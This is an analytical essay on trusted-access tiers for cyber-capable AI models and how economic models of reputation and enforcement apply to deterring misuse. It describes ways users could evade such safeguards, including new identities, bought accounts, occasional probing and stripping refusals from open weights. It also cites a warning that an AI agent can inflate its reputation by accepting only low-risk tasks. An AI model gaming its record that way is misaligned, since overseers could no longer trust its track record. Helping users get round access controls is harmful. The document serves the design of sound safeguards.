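Anthropic's published tests suggest that mistaken refusals are rare in Red Team Access. Claude Opus 5.5's success rate there was nearly identical to the 67.6% that ETV Bharat reports for the model without safeguards. The tests did not cover Defense members' everyday work.

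People without approval face many more refusals. Anthropic acknowledges in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that the safeguards on its general models block most cyber work, and says it is trying to reduce false positives for secure coding. Researchers therefore have a strong reason to seek approval, but little chance to build a record of responsible security work before they get it.

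Neither company appears to have published how many applicants it has turned away, how many members it has removed, or how many approved users it has caught misusing a model. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of software flaws, but not of its members' conduct. Without such a record, outsiders can't tell whether a programme has little misuse or fails to detect it.

Publishing removals by reason, without names, would let members see whether the companies withdraw access when they said they would. A single total would not help much, because ten removals among 200 members could mean that Anthropic chose members badly or that it monitored them well. Both companies can also withdraw access for things as different as a missing security key and an attempted attack.

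### Which security firms can compete

CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which both sell security products, were among Glasswing's launch partners. Competitors without access to Mythos had to use weaker models. In June, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* described this as a new centre of power in the industry and reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access.

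Membership is also useful in marketing. Anthropic declined to name the partners it added in June, but the data company Rubrik announced that it was one of them (Tolomia, 2026, *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*). *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence* (Lagonsin, 2026) covers a similar announcement by a security firm that had joined the Cyber Verification Program.

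The harm to competition remains a plausible prediction. Axios suggested watching whether approved firms start to build products that others can't match, but nobody seems to have measured this since. Some benefits reached outsiders. Large US banks with access to Mythos passed findings to community and regional banks without access. Glasswing's original rules kept findings inside the programme, but Anthropic later let partners share them with regulators, open-source maintainers and the public.

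OpenAI's head of national security policy, Sasha Baker, told CNN in April that the company should not be the "sole determinants" of who gets its tools. She also said cyber defence should not be only for the "Fortune 50" or other companies that can afford it. Gold's *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels* reported that OpenAI was opening its programme to vetted government bodies, from federal agencies down to local offices. But OpenAI still does the vetting, so it keeps much of the control over access that Baker said it should not hold alone.

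Anthropic defended a slower rollout by arguing that nobody had built safeguards strong enough for a general release, though it agreed that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would eventually need such tools. It has since added Mythos 5 to its own code-scanning product and is working with security companies to build the model into theirs. This gets the model's findings to more defenders, but it may also strengthen the firms that already have access, because a small vendor's customers can now buy a Mythos-based service from a larger rival.

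The October changes address more of the complaint, since small security firms can apply for Defense Access under published rules. A reputation tier could go further by giving a firm with no connections a way to earn more access. But it would favour early members, because Glasswing's partners could already show six months of use in October and a firm that Anthropic had kept out could show none.

### How the US government came to shape the lists

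Anthropic was already discussing Mythos with US officials when it launched Glasswing. In the programme's first months the company still chose its own partners, and some were foreign. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had received access.

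Later in June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop supplying certain advanced models to foreign users without a licence. In response, Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from the public and halted the rollout of Mythos 5. Techzine reported that the order did not explicitly cover Mythos Preview, which left Glasswing's members unsure whether it affected them. Dragos, a firm that protects industrial systems, confirmed that it still had the model. ENISA learned that it could not join after all. Techzine describes ENISA as having been invited, which suggests that the agency may never have used Mythos.

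Moon (2026), in *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*, reports that by 27 June Anthropic had permission to restore access for selected organisations. The export restrictions were temporary, but the government still had a part in choosing users after they ended.

In July, CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the Trump administration was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Constantin (2026) explained in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the partner lists for both Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak needed government approval under a programme called Gold Eagle. The White House called participation "voluntary", but CNBC's sources disputed this. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company may be formally free to refuse but think it unwise.

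The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes a government "trusted partner" programme that gives members the most advanced models before their public release. Many companies want to join, but people outside the administration do not understand how the programme works or how a company gets onto the list. By contrast, applicants to Anthropic's Red Team Access can read which certificates and test reports count.

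Government review has advantages. Officials may know things about an applicant that an AI company cannot, such as links to a foreign intelligence service, and unlike a company, they answer to voters. Anthropic still reviews every applicant for Specialized Access together with the US government. The drawback is that a refused applicant may never learn why, as with OpenAI's unexplained verification decisions.

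Access for outside safety testers has also changed. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, evaluated Mythos Preview and found it was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish. But the institute did not get Mythos 5.1 before the model launched on 1 September, the first time it had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to submit the model to the institute but gave it to similar US organisations. The report attributes the decision to Anthropic, so it is not clear evidence of government control.

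### What these changes rewarded

In none of these accounts did an organisation gain or lose access because of its own record of using AI. Glasswing's members gained access because their software was important. Foreign users lost access to Fable 5 because of where they were, and American users lost it with them. Dragos and ENISA both defend important systems, and no published report accuses either of misuse, but only Dragos kept its access.

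A security firm that wanted to protect its access in 2026 would have learned that lobbying Anthropic, cultivating officials in Washington and perhaps setting up an American subsidiary helped more than a year of careful use. Members could still lose access for misuse, but good conduct did not protect them from losing it for other reasons, so they had less to gain by behaving well.

This is evidence of how exposed such programmes are to politics, but it doesn't show that a conduct-based tier would fail. The June order affected whole models and lasted only briefly. Still, any provider that adopts a reputation tier will be subject to export law, so it needs a rule for interruptions that are not the user's fault. It could record a legal suspension separately from misconduct, tell the user which applies, and restore the previous tier when the restriction ends. Such a rule would not have prevented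 ENISA from losing its invitation, but it would let a member in the same position keep the record it had earned.

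## When the threat of losing access deters misuse

A simple formula shows how much misuse the threat of losing a tier can deter.

### The basic condition

Suppose a trusted tier is worth $v$ dollars a month more to a penetration tester than her outside option, which is whatever she could still use after losing the tier, such as a public or downloadable model. She values a dollar next month at $d$ dollars today, where $d$ is a little below 1. One act of misuse would gain her $g$ dollars. The provider notices the misuse and traces it to her with probability $p$, in which case she permanently loses the tier starting the following month.

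Exclusion costs her $dv$ next month, $d^2v$ the month after and so on, which adds up to $dv/(1-d)$. She faces that loss only if the provider catches her, so restraint pays when

$$g \le p \cdot \frac{d\,v}{1-d}$$

With illustrative values of $v$ = \$2,000, $d$ = 0.98 and $p$ = 0.3, permanent exclusion would cost her \$98,000 in present value. The threat deters misuse worth up to 30% of that, or \$29,400. The limit is the same if she could repeat the misuse every month until the provider caught her, because she would face the same choice each month.

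The tier is worth far more to some users than to others. A firm that earns $50,000 a month from it would risk its access only for a gain above $735,000, while a hobbyist who values it at $100 a month might do so for $1,500. The threat therefore works best on established businesses. But a dishonest employee keeps the gain from misuse even if the firm loses access, so the firm has to discipline its own staff.

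Deterrence depends on the user's gain from misuse, which may be far smaller than the harm. A tester who could sell an exploit for $5,000 might cause millions of dollars in damage, but a threat worth $29,400 would still deter her.

The detection probability is the hardest number to estimate, because a provider sees the request for attack code but usually not the attack. Anthropic and OpenAI have not published figures that would help, so the 0.3 is a guess. Deterrence depends on the user's own estimate of this probability, and she has little reason to think it is high if the provider never reports catching anyone.

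Two common events lower the limit sharply. An open model may become as capable as the tier's models, after which she loses nothing by being excluded. She may also lose access for reasons unrelated to her conduct, such as an export order or a fault in the verification system. If 5% of users lose access this way each month, $d$ falls from 0.98 to 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.931.

| Situation | Largest gain the threat deters |
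|---|---|
| The tier keeps its lead, and only misuse ends access | $29,400 |
| 5% of users lose access each month for unrelated reasons | $8,100 |
| An open model matches the tier after four months | $2,280 |
| Both of these happen | $2,010 |
| An open model catches up after four months, but a new model restores the tier's lead every six months | $20,000 |

The last row shows why a provider should tie good standing to future models as well as the current one. A user who loses access to a single model loses a few months' advantage. If exclusion also covers every later model, she loses a new advantage with each release, and the limit regains most of its original size.

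Slow detection weakens the threat of losing access much more when open models can catch up with the tier. If the tier never lost its lead, finding the misuse six months late would lower the limit only from $29,400 to about $26,000. But the same delay would remove the threat entirely if an open model caught up after four months and the tier got no new model.

### A valued position as discipline

The condition adapts a model of employment. In *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984) explain why wages do not fall until everyone who wants a job has one. Employers cannot watch workers all the time. If a worker fired for shirking could immediately find an equally good job, he would lose nothing by being fired, and everybody would shirk. Each firm therefore tries to pay more than the going wage. When all firms do this, they hire fewer people, and the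 resulting unemployment makes losing a job costly even though every firm pays the same.

Their no-shirking condition can be rearranged as

$$e \le q \cdot \frac{w - e - u}{r + b}$$

where $e$ is the effort a worker saves by shirking, $q$ the rate at which employers catch shirkers, $w$ the wage and $u$ the value of being unemployed, expressed as an income. The top of the fraction is what an honest worker gains from having the job, like $v$ above. At the bottom, $r$ measures impatience and $b$ the rate at which workers lose jobs for unrelated reasons. A higher $b$ weakens discipline because, as Shapiro and Stiglitz put it, someone who will have to leave anyway "might as well cheat on the firm".

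A rival provider can undermine the threat about as much as an open model can. If the excluded tester can get equivalent approval from a competitor after four months on average, the limit drops to about $2,220, almost the same as when an open model catches up in that time. Shapiro and Stiglitz assume that all workers are alike, so being fired carries no stigma with the next employer. Losing access usually carries no stigma with the next provider either, because that provider cannot see the first one's records.

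Quick readmission also weakens the deterrent. If exclusion lasted one month, the tester would risk her access for anything worth more than $588. Anthropic's help page sets no minimum period of exclusion for misuse, so applicants cannot tell how much they stand to lose. A published minimum of a year or two would make the threat much clearer, but it would also do more harm to anyone wrongly removed.

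In the employment model, firms fire shirkers rather than cut their pay, because a worker on lower pay has less to lose and would shirk again. A demoted AI user also has less to lose, but demotion removes the more dangerous capability along with the benefit, so a provider can use it where a pay cut would not work.

The threat of losing access also depends on a promise that users who behave well will keep it. MacLeod and Malcomson (1989) point out that a contract enforced by dismissal includes an unwritten promise to keep the worker on if the work is satisfactory. Both sides have to believe in that promise. Providers that reserve the right to withdraw access at their sole discretion make the threat credible, but they leave it unclear whether good behavior will protect a user's access.

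### How far behind open models are

Nobody can exclude a user from an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The UK's AI Security Institute explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that monitoring, classifiers and bans all require control over access to the model, and that users with the weights can often reverse its trained refusals easily. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic, which controls access to Claude, banned and reported accounts whose use of it could have supported biological weapons development. Anthropic could not have done this if the users had run a model on their own machines.

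The most general estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many benchmark results into one capabilities index. In May 2026, it took the best open model available on each day since 1 January and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, or six if the open model had to score strictly higher than the closed one. The best closed model led the best open one by an average of eight points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

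The true lag may be longer. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though it adds that some hosting companies run open models badly, which makes them look weaker than they are. Companies also keep some of their best models out of public comparisons, and a trusted tier may offer these models.

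For cyber work, AISI put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months in 2025. On 70 short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On a simulated attack on a corporate network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI regards the second comparison as weaker evidence because it ran fewer such tests.

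In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's cyber index and found a lag of six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3. The two organisations used different tests, so this does not mean the gap has widened again. A seven-month lag would raise the tester's limit to about $3,900, still far below $29,400.

An average hides large differences between tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint British and American evaluation in which Kimi K3, then the best open model for offensive cyber work, was far behind frontier US models at developing exploits for flaws in Google's Chrome browser, though it helped without refusing. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports a much smaller gap in tests by the evaluation company Vals, in which models tried to break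 into simulated company networks. GPT-6 Sol with restricted Daybreak access met about 81% of the objectives, and an open DeepSeek model met 73%. In the harder of two scenarios, they scored 27 and 21 out of 31.

An attempt with DeepSeek cost $2 to $3, compared with $17 to $46 with GPT-6 Sol. A misuser who loses access could therefore make several attempts with the weaker model for the price of one with the stronger. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists an October result in which GLM-5.3 produced working exploits from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users, at roughly $1,000 per exploit. Working from a published fix is easier than finding an unknown flaw, but the resulting exploit can still be used against people who have not received the update.

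Open models also reduce what honest users stand to lose. CBS News reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, turned to open models to investigate a break-in after Claude's safeguards blocked the company's reverse engineering. A defender who already has a good open model loses less when removed from a trusted tier. For someone without that alternative, stricter safeguards on the public models make the trusted tier more valuable.

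In late 2026, a new release restored the lead over open-weight models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that when the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November, it matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points to Kimi's 337. A user excluded only from Fable 5.1 would have lost an advantage lasting about two months. With the tester's numbers, the threat of that loss deters misuse worth up to $1,160. A user also excluded from Fable 5.2 and its successors would have lost much more.

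Anthropic has moved some way towards this by automatically evaluating existing members of its cyber programme for access to newer models. It would also have to promise that members in good standing will normally get access.

### Behaving well to look trustworthy

So far the user has expected the tier to continue indefinitely. Suppose instead that the provider announces that the tier will close after twelve months. In the final month, the threat of losing access no longer deters her, because her access is about to end anyway. A provider that foresees this would close the tier a month early, but then the eleventh month becomes the last and the same problem arises. Applying the same reasoning to each earlier month implies that the provider should never open the tier.

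Economists illustrate this puzzle with a chain store that faces a local competitor in one town after another. Fighting a competitor with low prices costs the chain more than sharing the market, so it is worthwhile only if it deters later competitors. In the last town there are no later competitors to deter, so the chain shares the market. The last competitor expects this whatever happened before, so fighting in the second-to-last town wouldn't deter anyone either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, so the chain never fights.

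*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) showed that the result changes if competitors think there is a slight chance that the chain enjoys fighting. Even a chain that doesn't enjoy it then gains by fighting early, because giving in would reveal its true motives. *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) reached a similar conclusion.

In an access scheme, the provider is unsure whether a user is conscientious. If it believes that some users would never misuse the tier, it has a reason to keep the tier open to people with clean records. An unscrupulous user then benefits from behaving like a conscientious one, because a single detected violation would reveal that she isn't. She does refrain from misuse for a time, but in these models her restraint tends to break down as the end of the relationship approaches, when her reputation has little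 value left.

The threat of losing access weakens when users know their access is about to end. A provider should therefore avoid giving users a known end date, and be careful when it retires a model or closes a programme. Letting users carry their access over to later models also helps. The threat is similarly weak against a patient misuser, who behaves well to keep access for one later act of misuse.

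### Harrington's two groups

A provider may hesitate to impose a penalty as severe as permanent exclusion when the log is ambiguous. Harrington (1988), in *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted*, showed how a regulator can get more compliance from mild penalties by moving firms between two groups. He wanted to explain a puzzle in American environmental regulation, which *Regulatory dealing* summarises. Firms complied much of the time, even though the Environmental Protection Agency rarely pursued the violators it found and the penalties a pursued firm could expect were small compared with the cost of compliance.

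The scheme works as follows:

1. The regulator inspects one group of firms lightly and another heavily, with higher fines in the heavy group.
2. A firm caught violating in the light group moves to the heavy group.
3. A firm that passes an inspection in the heavy group can return to the light group. One that fails pays the fine and stays.

Suppose compliance costs a firm $2,000 a month. In the light group, the regulator inspects it in 10% of months and imposes no fine. In the heavy group, the regulator inspects it in 50% of months and fines violators $1,000. The expected fine in the heavy group is only $500 a month, so a firm that had to stay there whatever it did would keep violating and pay the fines.

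But passing an inspection returns the firm to the light group, where it can expect to save $2,000 a month for about ten months before it is caught at the next inspection. Because of that prospect, and with the same monthly discount factor of 0.98, the firm will comply in the heavy group as long as compliance costs less than about $2,580 a month, five times the expected fine. Harrington called this added incentive leverage.

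On average, the firm spends one month in six in the heavy group, complies during that month, and never pays a fine. The regulator therefore inspects it one month in six. If the regulator instead inspected it with a one-in-six chance every month, with the same $1,000 fine, the expected penalty would be $167 and the firm would never comply.

Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, found a version that needs fewer inspections. It moves firms into the heavy group at random and lets them out only after an inspection finds them compliant. In the example, the firm always violates in the light group, so inspections there serve only to move it to the heavy group. Moving 10% of firms at random each month would give the firm the same incentive with half as many inspections.

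Harrington's model fits the puzzle but does not prove that firms reason this way. *Regulatory dealing* offers another explanation, in which the agency tolerates violations in some areas to win more compliance in others. *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) found that laboratory participants' behaviour changed less sharply than the model predicts.

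An AI provider could move a user who makes suspicious requests into a closely monitored group and restore her normal access after a period of clean, relevant work. Because she could regain access, she would have a reason to behave well while monitored, and the provider could act on weaker evidence than it would need for a permanent ban.

The light group is the dangerous part, because the firm in the example violates all the time there. A regulator may accept some excess pollution in return for cheaper enforcement, but a provider cannot accept an occasional attack on a hospital. A trusted AI tier should therefore reward users with more capability without relaxing the monitoring. Friesen's random moves also need care because, although random audits would raise the chance of detection, random demotions would take access from people who had done nothing wrong and weaken the incentive in the same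 way as the 5% monthly loss.

### Users whom the threat cannot deter

Scholz's *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* models regulators and firms that meet repeatedly. They cooperate only if regulators punish evasion but also forgive it, and firms care enough about future encounters to give up a short-term gain. Some of the people who most worry AI developers do not care about future encounters, so the threat of losing access would not deter them.

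The threat of losing access cannot deter someone who wants a single gain worth far more than the access, even if detection is certain. The tester in the original example would lose at most $98,000, so exclusion cannot deter a theft worth $1 million. To deter that theft at a detection probability of 0.3, the tier would have to be worth about $68,000 a month to her. If she wants to cause harm for its own sake, there may be no amount that would stop her.

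Others do not expect to keep using the tool. An employee may be about to leave, a firm may be close to bankruptcy, or a criminal may need only one exploit. If the tester's $d$ were 0.5, so that she valued next month half as much as this one, the limit would fall to $600.

Prosecution can deter some of these people, and identity checks support a reputation tier by making prosecution easier. If half of those caught misusing the tier also faced a punishment they would pay $500,000 to avoid, the tester's limit would rise from $29,400 to $104,400. This helps against thieves whom the courts can reach and who want to avoid prison.

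The threat of losing access is much less effective against someone acting for a foreign state. The state can shelter its agent from prosecution, pay for another company to apply for access, and supply other tools in the meantime. The agent may also value the tier only for the operation, so $v$, the value of keeping access, is close to zero once the operation is over.

With these users, a provider has to rely on selection or hard limits. Selection needs evidence other than good behaviour in a lower tier, because these users can behave well for as long as they need to. Background checks or a government review may identify some of them.

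A hard limit, such as Anthropic's ban on the mass destruction of data, applies regardless of the user's record. A provider could also allow attack code only for systems whose owners have confirmed the test, or cap how much of it one account can produce. Either measure would reduce the gain from misuse rather than raise the penalty. Such limits are only as effective as the safeguards that enforce them, and they block some legitimate testing.

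## How reputation schemes fail in theory

The deterrence formula assumes that a violation stays on a user's record permanently, that the record stays with whoever earned it, and that the provider judges it accurately and fairly. Economists have modelled most of the ways these assumptions can fail, usually with sellers and customers in place of users and providers.

### Building a record in order to spend it

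Many record systems show only recent conduct. *Limited records and reputation bubbles* (Liu and Skrzypacz, 2014) studies a long-lived seller who meets a series of customers, each of whom sees only the seller's last few periods of behaviour. After cheating someone, an opportunistic seller behaves well until the bad period drops out of view, then cheats a customer who sees a clean record.

Customers who can still see a seller's past cheating know he is willing to cheat, but they trust him more the longer he goes without cheating, because they expect him to wait until it is more profitable. Liu and Skrzypacz call this a reputation bubble. The informed customers gain from it at the expense of later, uninformed ones.

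A provider that looked only at the last twelve months would invite the same cycle. Permanent exclusion from a tier would cost the penetration tester $98,000, but a year's exclusion would cost her about $21,100. With a 30% chance of detection, the threat of a year's exclusion would deter misuse worth up to $6,300, down from $29,400. Having to wait a year would hardly discourage someone seeking a larger prize. At the tester's discount rate, a $1 million theft delayed by a year is still worth $785,000 to her today.

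Remembering everything creates a different problem, because each new piece of conduct matters less as the record grows. Bengt Holmström's 1999 model of managers' careers explains why. Nobody knows how able a manager is, including the manager, so employers infer it from his results and he works hard to impress them. Suppose their first impression carries as much weight as one month's results. After $t$ months, the latest month then has a weight of

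$$\frac{1}{t+1}$$

in their estimate. That is a half after the first month, 1/13 after a year and 1/61 after five years. The manager's effort fades as his results lose their influence. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”*, corrected some mathematical errors in the model and found that the results stayed qualitatively the same.

The problem is worse when observers see behaviour only through unreliable signals, as a provider does when it relies on automated flags. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) proved that nobody can then indefinitely keep up a reputation for acting against their short-term interest.

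Suppose conscientious users trigger a flag in 5% of months, and users who probe the safeguards trigger one in 15%. If the provider is 50% sure that a user is conscientious, one flag lowers its confidence to 25%. If it is 99% sure, one flag lowers it only to 97%. A long-trusted user can therefore probe occasionally and lose almost none of the provider's trust. If she probes every month, the provider will eventually catch her, but with these numbers its confidence would take more than five years on average to fall from 99% to 50%.

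The provider cannot solve this problem by assuming that its threat makes everyone behave. If the provider were certain that even unscrupulous users would behave this month, it would treat every flag as a false alarm. Flags would then have no consequences, and unscrupulous users would have no reason to behave.

This result describes the long run. Early in a relationship, concern for reputation can still strongly influence a patient player. Cripps and colleagues suggest that reputations last only if something keeps renewing uncertainty about what a player is like, such as the possibility that the player's character changes. Firms fit this fairly well, since their staff and owners change.

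A provider can keep recent conduct important by letting old good conduct fade from the score, as Hu and colleagues do. It can also commit to a fixed rule, such as demoting a user for every confirmed violation, however long the user's clean record. Cripps and colleagues' proof covers observers who act on their current beliefs, so it would not apply to a provider that stuck to such a rule. Serious confirmed violations should fade much more slowly than good conduct, because in Liu and Skrzypacz's model, a seller can cheat repeatedly only if customers can no longer see his past cheating.

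### Starting again or buying a good name

A user can also escape a bad record by returning under a new name. Friedman and Resnick's *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001) models a large online community whose members meet in random pairs and each choose whether to cooperate or cheat. A member always gains more by cheating, but both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat. Everyone can look up the history of any name, but changing names is free. If the community trusts newcomers, a member can cheat, take a new name and cheat again.

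To prevent this, established members can treat newcomers badly for a while, so that starting again is costly. Friedman and Resnick call this paying dues. A gentler rule would distrust newcomers only after somebody had cheated in the previous period, but in a large group somebody nearly always has, if only by mistake. They proved that once such mistakes are possible, no stable arrangement does significantly better than dues. If a fraction $\alpha$ of members leaves and is replaced each period, the most the community can achieve, as a share of full cooperation, is about

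$$1 - \frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha}$$

Dues reduce the community's benefit by about 5% of what is possible when a tenth of members leave each period, and by about 14% when a quarter leave.

In an access scheme, the dues are a probation period for newcomers. If a banned user can return immediately under a new name, a permanent ban lasts only as long as that probation. With a twelve-month probation, the threat of a ban again deters the penetration tester only from misuse worth up to $6,300. Doubling the probation would raise that limit to $11,300, but every honest newcomer who valued the tier as she does would lose about $37,700 by waiting two years for it.

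Friedman and Resnick found that having newcomers pay dues to established members is more efficient than a slow start, in which newcomers begin with low stakes. But they counted only the members' own gains and losses. A provider that worries about harm to outsiders has good reason to prefer a slow start, because it limits the damage a malicious new user can do.

An entry fee is another way to make a new identity costly. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, a given sum matters a hundred times less to wealthy members than to poor ones. A fee high enough to stop the wealthy from cheating and paying to rejoin would keep the poor out. An AI provider that charged such a fee would turn away an independent researcher who couldn't afford it but admit a well-funded criminal group.

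Their preferred solution is a once-in-a-lifetime identifier. An intermediary checks who each person is and gives them a single pseudonym for each community. With the right cryptography, even the intermediary need not know which pseudonym belongs to whom. The AI companies' identity checks could already go much of the way towards limiting each individual to one identity, though without the anonymity. Companies are harder to limit in this way because one person can register several. Anthropic requires a small testing firm to have been registered for at least a year, but a misuser could meet that rule by registering a firm a year in advance.

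Users who keep their name may still hide the worst parts of its history. Pei (2023), in *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records*, models a firm that is either honest or willing to provide poor service and then pay a small sum to delete the evidence. Customers cannot see how many entries a firm has deleted, so they trust it little until it has a long good record, even if it is honest. The dishonest firm still tries to build a reputation, but this takes so long that it gains almost nothing overall. This happens even if only a small share of firms can delete records.

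An AI user could similarly test the safeguards through one account and apply for promotion with another. A company with zero data retention on some accounts could do its riskier work on those. Pei also considers whether honest firms could fix the problem by showing only part of their history, so that newcomers looked less suspicious by comparison. This helps only if enough firms are honest to begin with.

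A misuser who does not want to build a long record may be able to buy one. Tadelis (1999), in *What's in a Name?*, models a market in which firms trade their names and clients cannot see that a name has changed hands. He finds no equilibrium in which only good firms buy good names, because a good name would then prove quality and bad firms would want to buy one too. In Tadelis (2001), *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information*, the price of a name rises after a success and falls after a failure.

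One benefit of this trade is that owners who can sell their name when they leave have a reason to behave well until the end, according to later work by Tadelis that Friedman and Resnick cite. That would help with users whose access is about to expire, but the highest bidder for a trusted account may be the person with the most to gain from misusing it. A retiring tester might accept a few thousand dollars for her account, and someone planning a $1 million theft could easily pay that.

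Anyone who bought a testing firm would also acquire several things that Anthropic accepts as evidence from such firms, including the registration date and the vulnerability credits in the firm's name. A provider should therefore treat a change of ownership as a new application, and keep conduct records for the named staff as well as for the firm.

### When honest users avoid useful work

Suppose a hospital asks a researcher with trusted access to test its patient-records system. The job would earn her $1,000 and be worth $20,000 to the public. Because she needs attack code for medical software, there is a 10% chance that the provider will wrongly flag the work as misuse and permanently remove her from a tier worth $98,000 to her. Her expected loss of $9,800 is more than the job pays, so she declines. Even after subtracting that loss, the job would have produced a net benefit to society of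 $11,200.

Making the tier more valuable would increase her caution. If $L$ is what she would lose by exclusion, $p$ the chance that the provider catches real misuse and $f$ the chance that it wrongly flags a legitimate task, the threat deters

$$\text{misuse worth up to } pL \quad \text{and} \quad \text{legitimate work worth less than } fL$$

to her. With $p$ at 30% and $f$ at 10%, the first limit is three times the second, whatever the tier is worth. The provider can improve this ratio only by judging more accurately.

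In 2003 the economists Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki described a more damaging version of the problem, using a car mechanic as their example. Some cars need a new engine and others only a tune-up. A dishonest mechanic always replaces the engine. Motorists can see which repairs a mechanic has done, but not which ones the cars needed. An honest mechanic therefore avoids replacing engines, even when he should, because it would make him look dishonest. Motorists realise this and stop coming.

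Pei identifies two conditions behind this collapse and also attributes them to a later paper by Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, *When is Reputation Bad?* The first is that customers cannot reliably tell honest players from bad ones by their actions. The second is that customers can stop all further learning by staying away. An access scheme can meet both conditions. The provider often cannot tell an authorised attack from a criminal one, and if it closes the tier, it gets no more evidence about the people who used it.

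Users' caution about being flagged can also reinforce itself. Imagine a tier with 95 conscientious users and five unscrupulous ones, all of whom ask for attack code against hospital software. If 40 of the conscientious users ask too, 11% of those asking are unscrupulous. If fear of being flagged cuts the 40 to five, the share rises to 50%. Reviewers would then be right to treat such requests with more suspicion, which would deter the few conscientious users still making them.

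Users who avoid sensitive work build spotless records. *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns that an AI agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks, and a human user can do the same. The provider would then promote users whose records don't show whether they can be trusted with attack code.

*Experts and Their Records*, by Frankel and Schwarz, describes a similar market that can work. An expert chooses between a profitable major treatment and a less profitable minor one, and customers never learn which one they needed. In one equilibrium, experts always choose the treatment the customer needs, because customers' later behaviour rewards them for choosing the minor one. This suggests that a record can support honest choices if the rewards offset the extra profit from dishonest ones.

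The researcher is tempted to turn the hospital down. A provider could offset this temptation by giving her credit for sensitive work that the system's owner has confirmed in advance. The confirmation would also make the provider less likely to flag her work by mistake. Anthropic already asks companies that test their own systems to have someone with authority approve each test, and it could let users submit those approvals with their requests.

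### A provider that profits from the users it judges

The provider decides whether to keep a user and also earns money from keeping her. Friedman and Resnick touch on this conflict when they mention that a community's operator might keep entry fees as profit. Such an operator would earn another fee each time a banned member signed up again.

The conflict affects ordinary subscriptions too. Suppose a provider bears a tenth of the harm its users cause, through lawsuits, lost business and bad publicity. It earns $500 a month from a large customer and $20 a month from a small one. Each customer values access to the tier at $98,000. A review finds a 1% chance that the large customer will cause $20 million of damage, and a 0.1% chance that the small one will.

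| | Large customer | Small customer |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's future income from the account | $24,500 | $980 |
| Expected harm to others | $200,000 | $20,000 |
| Part of that harm the provider bears | $20,000 | $2,000 |
| Most profitable decision for the provider | Keep | Remove |
| Best decision counting everyone's gains and losses | Remove | Keep |

The provider gets both decisions wrong. It keeps the dangerous customer because of the income, and drops the safer one because it ignores how much she values the tier. It also ignores how her work benefits the public. Newspapers may blame a provider for an attack that used its model, but they are unlikely to blame it for banning a researcher who would have found a flaw.

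Large customers will notice if the provider is reluctant to remove them. If it acts on only half of the violations it traces to them, the threat of removal deters violations worth up to $14,700 to the customer, down from $29,400. Anthropic regularly publishes the number of accounts it bans, but without a breakdown by customer size or revenue, outsiders cannot check whether revenue affects its decisions.

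Greater legal liability would fix only one of the two mistakes. Once the provider bore more than about 12% of the harm, it would drop the large customer, but it would also have even more reason to drop the small one. A better remedy is to give the decision to reviewers who earn the same whatever they decide. They could be a separate team inside the company, but an outside body would be more independent if the company could not replace it for being too strict.

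### What each remedy makes worse

| Remedy | What it helps with | What it can make worse |
|---|---|---|
| Probation for newcomers | Identity reset | Trade in established accounts |
| Deposits that misusers forfeit | Misuse by users about to leave | Excessive caution; conflicts of interest if the provider keeps the money |
| Random audits | Occasional misuse by long-trusted users | Excessive caution if auditors make mistakes |
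| Caps on what a tier unlocks | Building a record for one large act of misuse | Identity reset, because extra accounts get around the cap |
| Records that expire | Excessive caution | Building a record in order to spend it |
| Appeals | Excessive caution | Conflicts of interest if the provider decides them; second chances for misusers |

Only audits and appeals can make the provider's judgement more accurate. The other remedies mainly change how much is at stake or how long a user must wait. Probation, for example, gives an impatient misuser a reason to buy an account that has already completed it. Someone who valued the tier as much as the tester does would pay up to $21,100 to skip a twelve-month wait.

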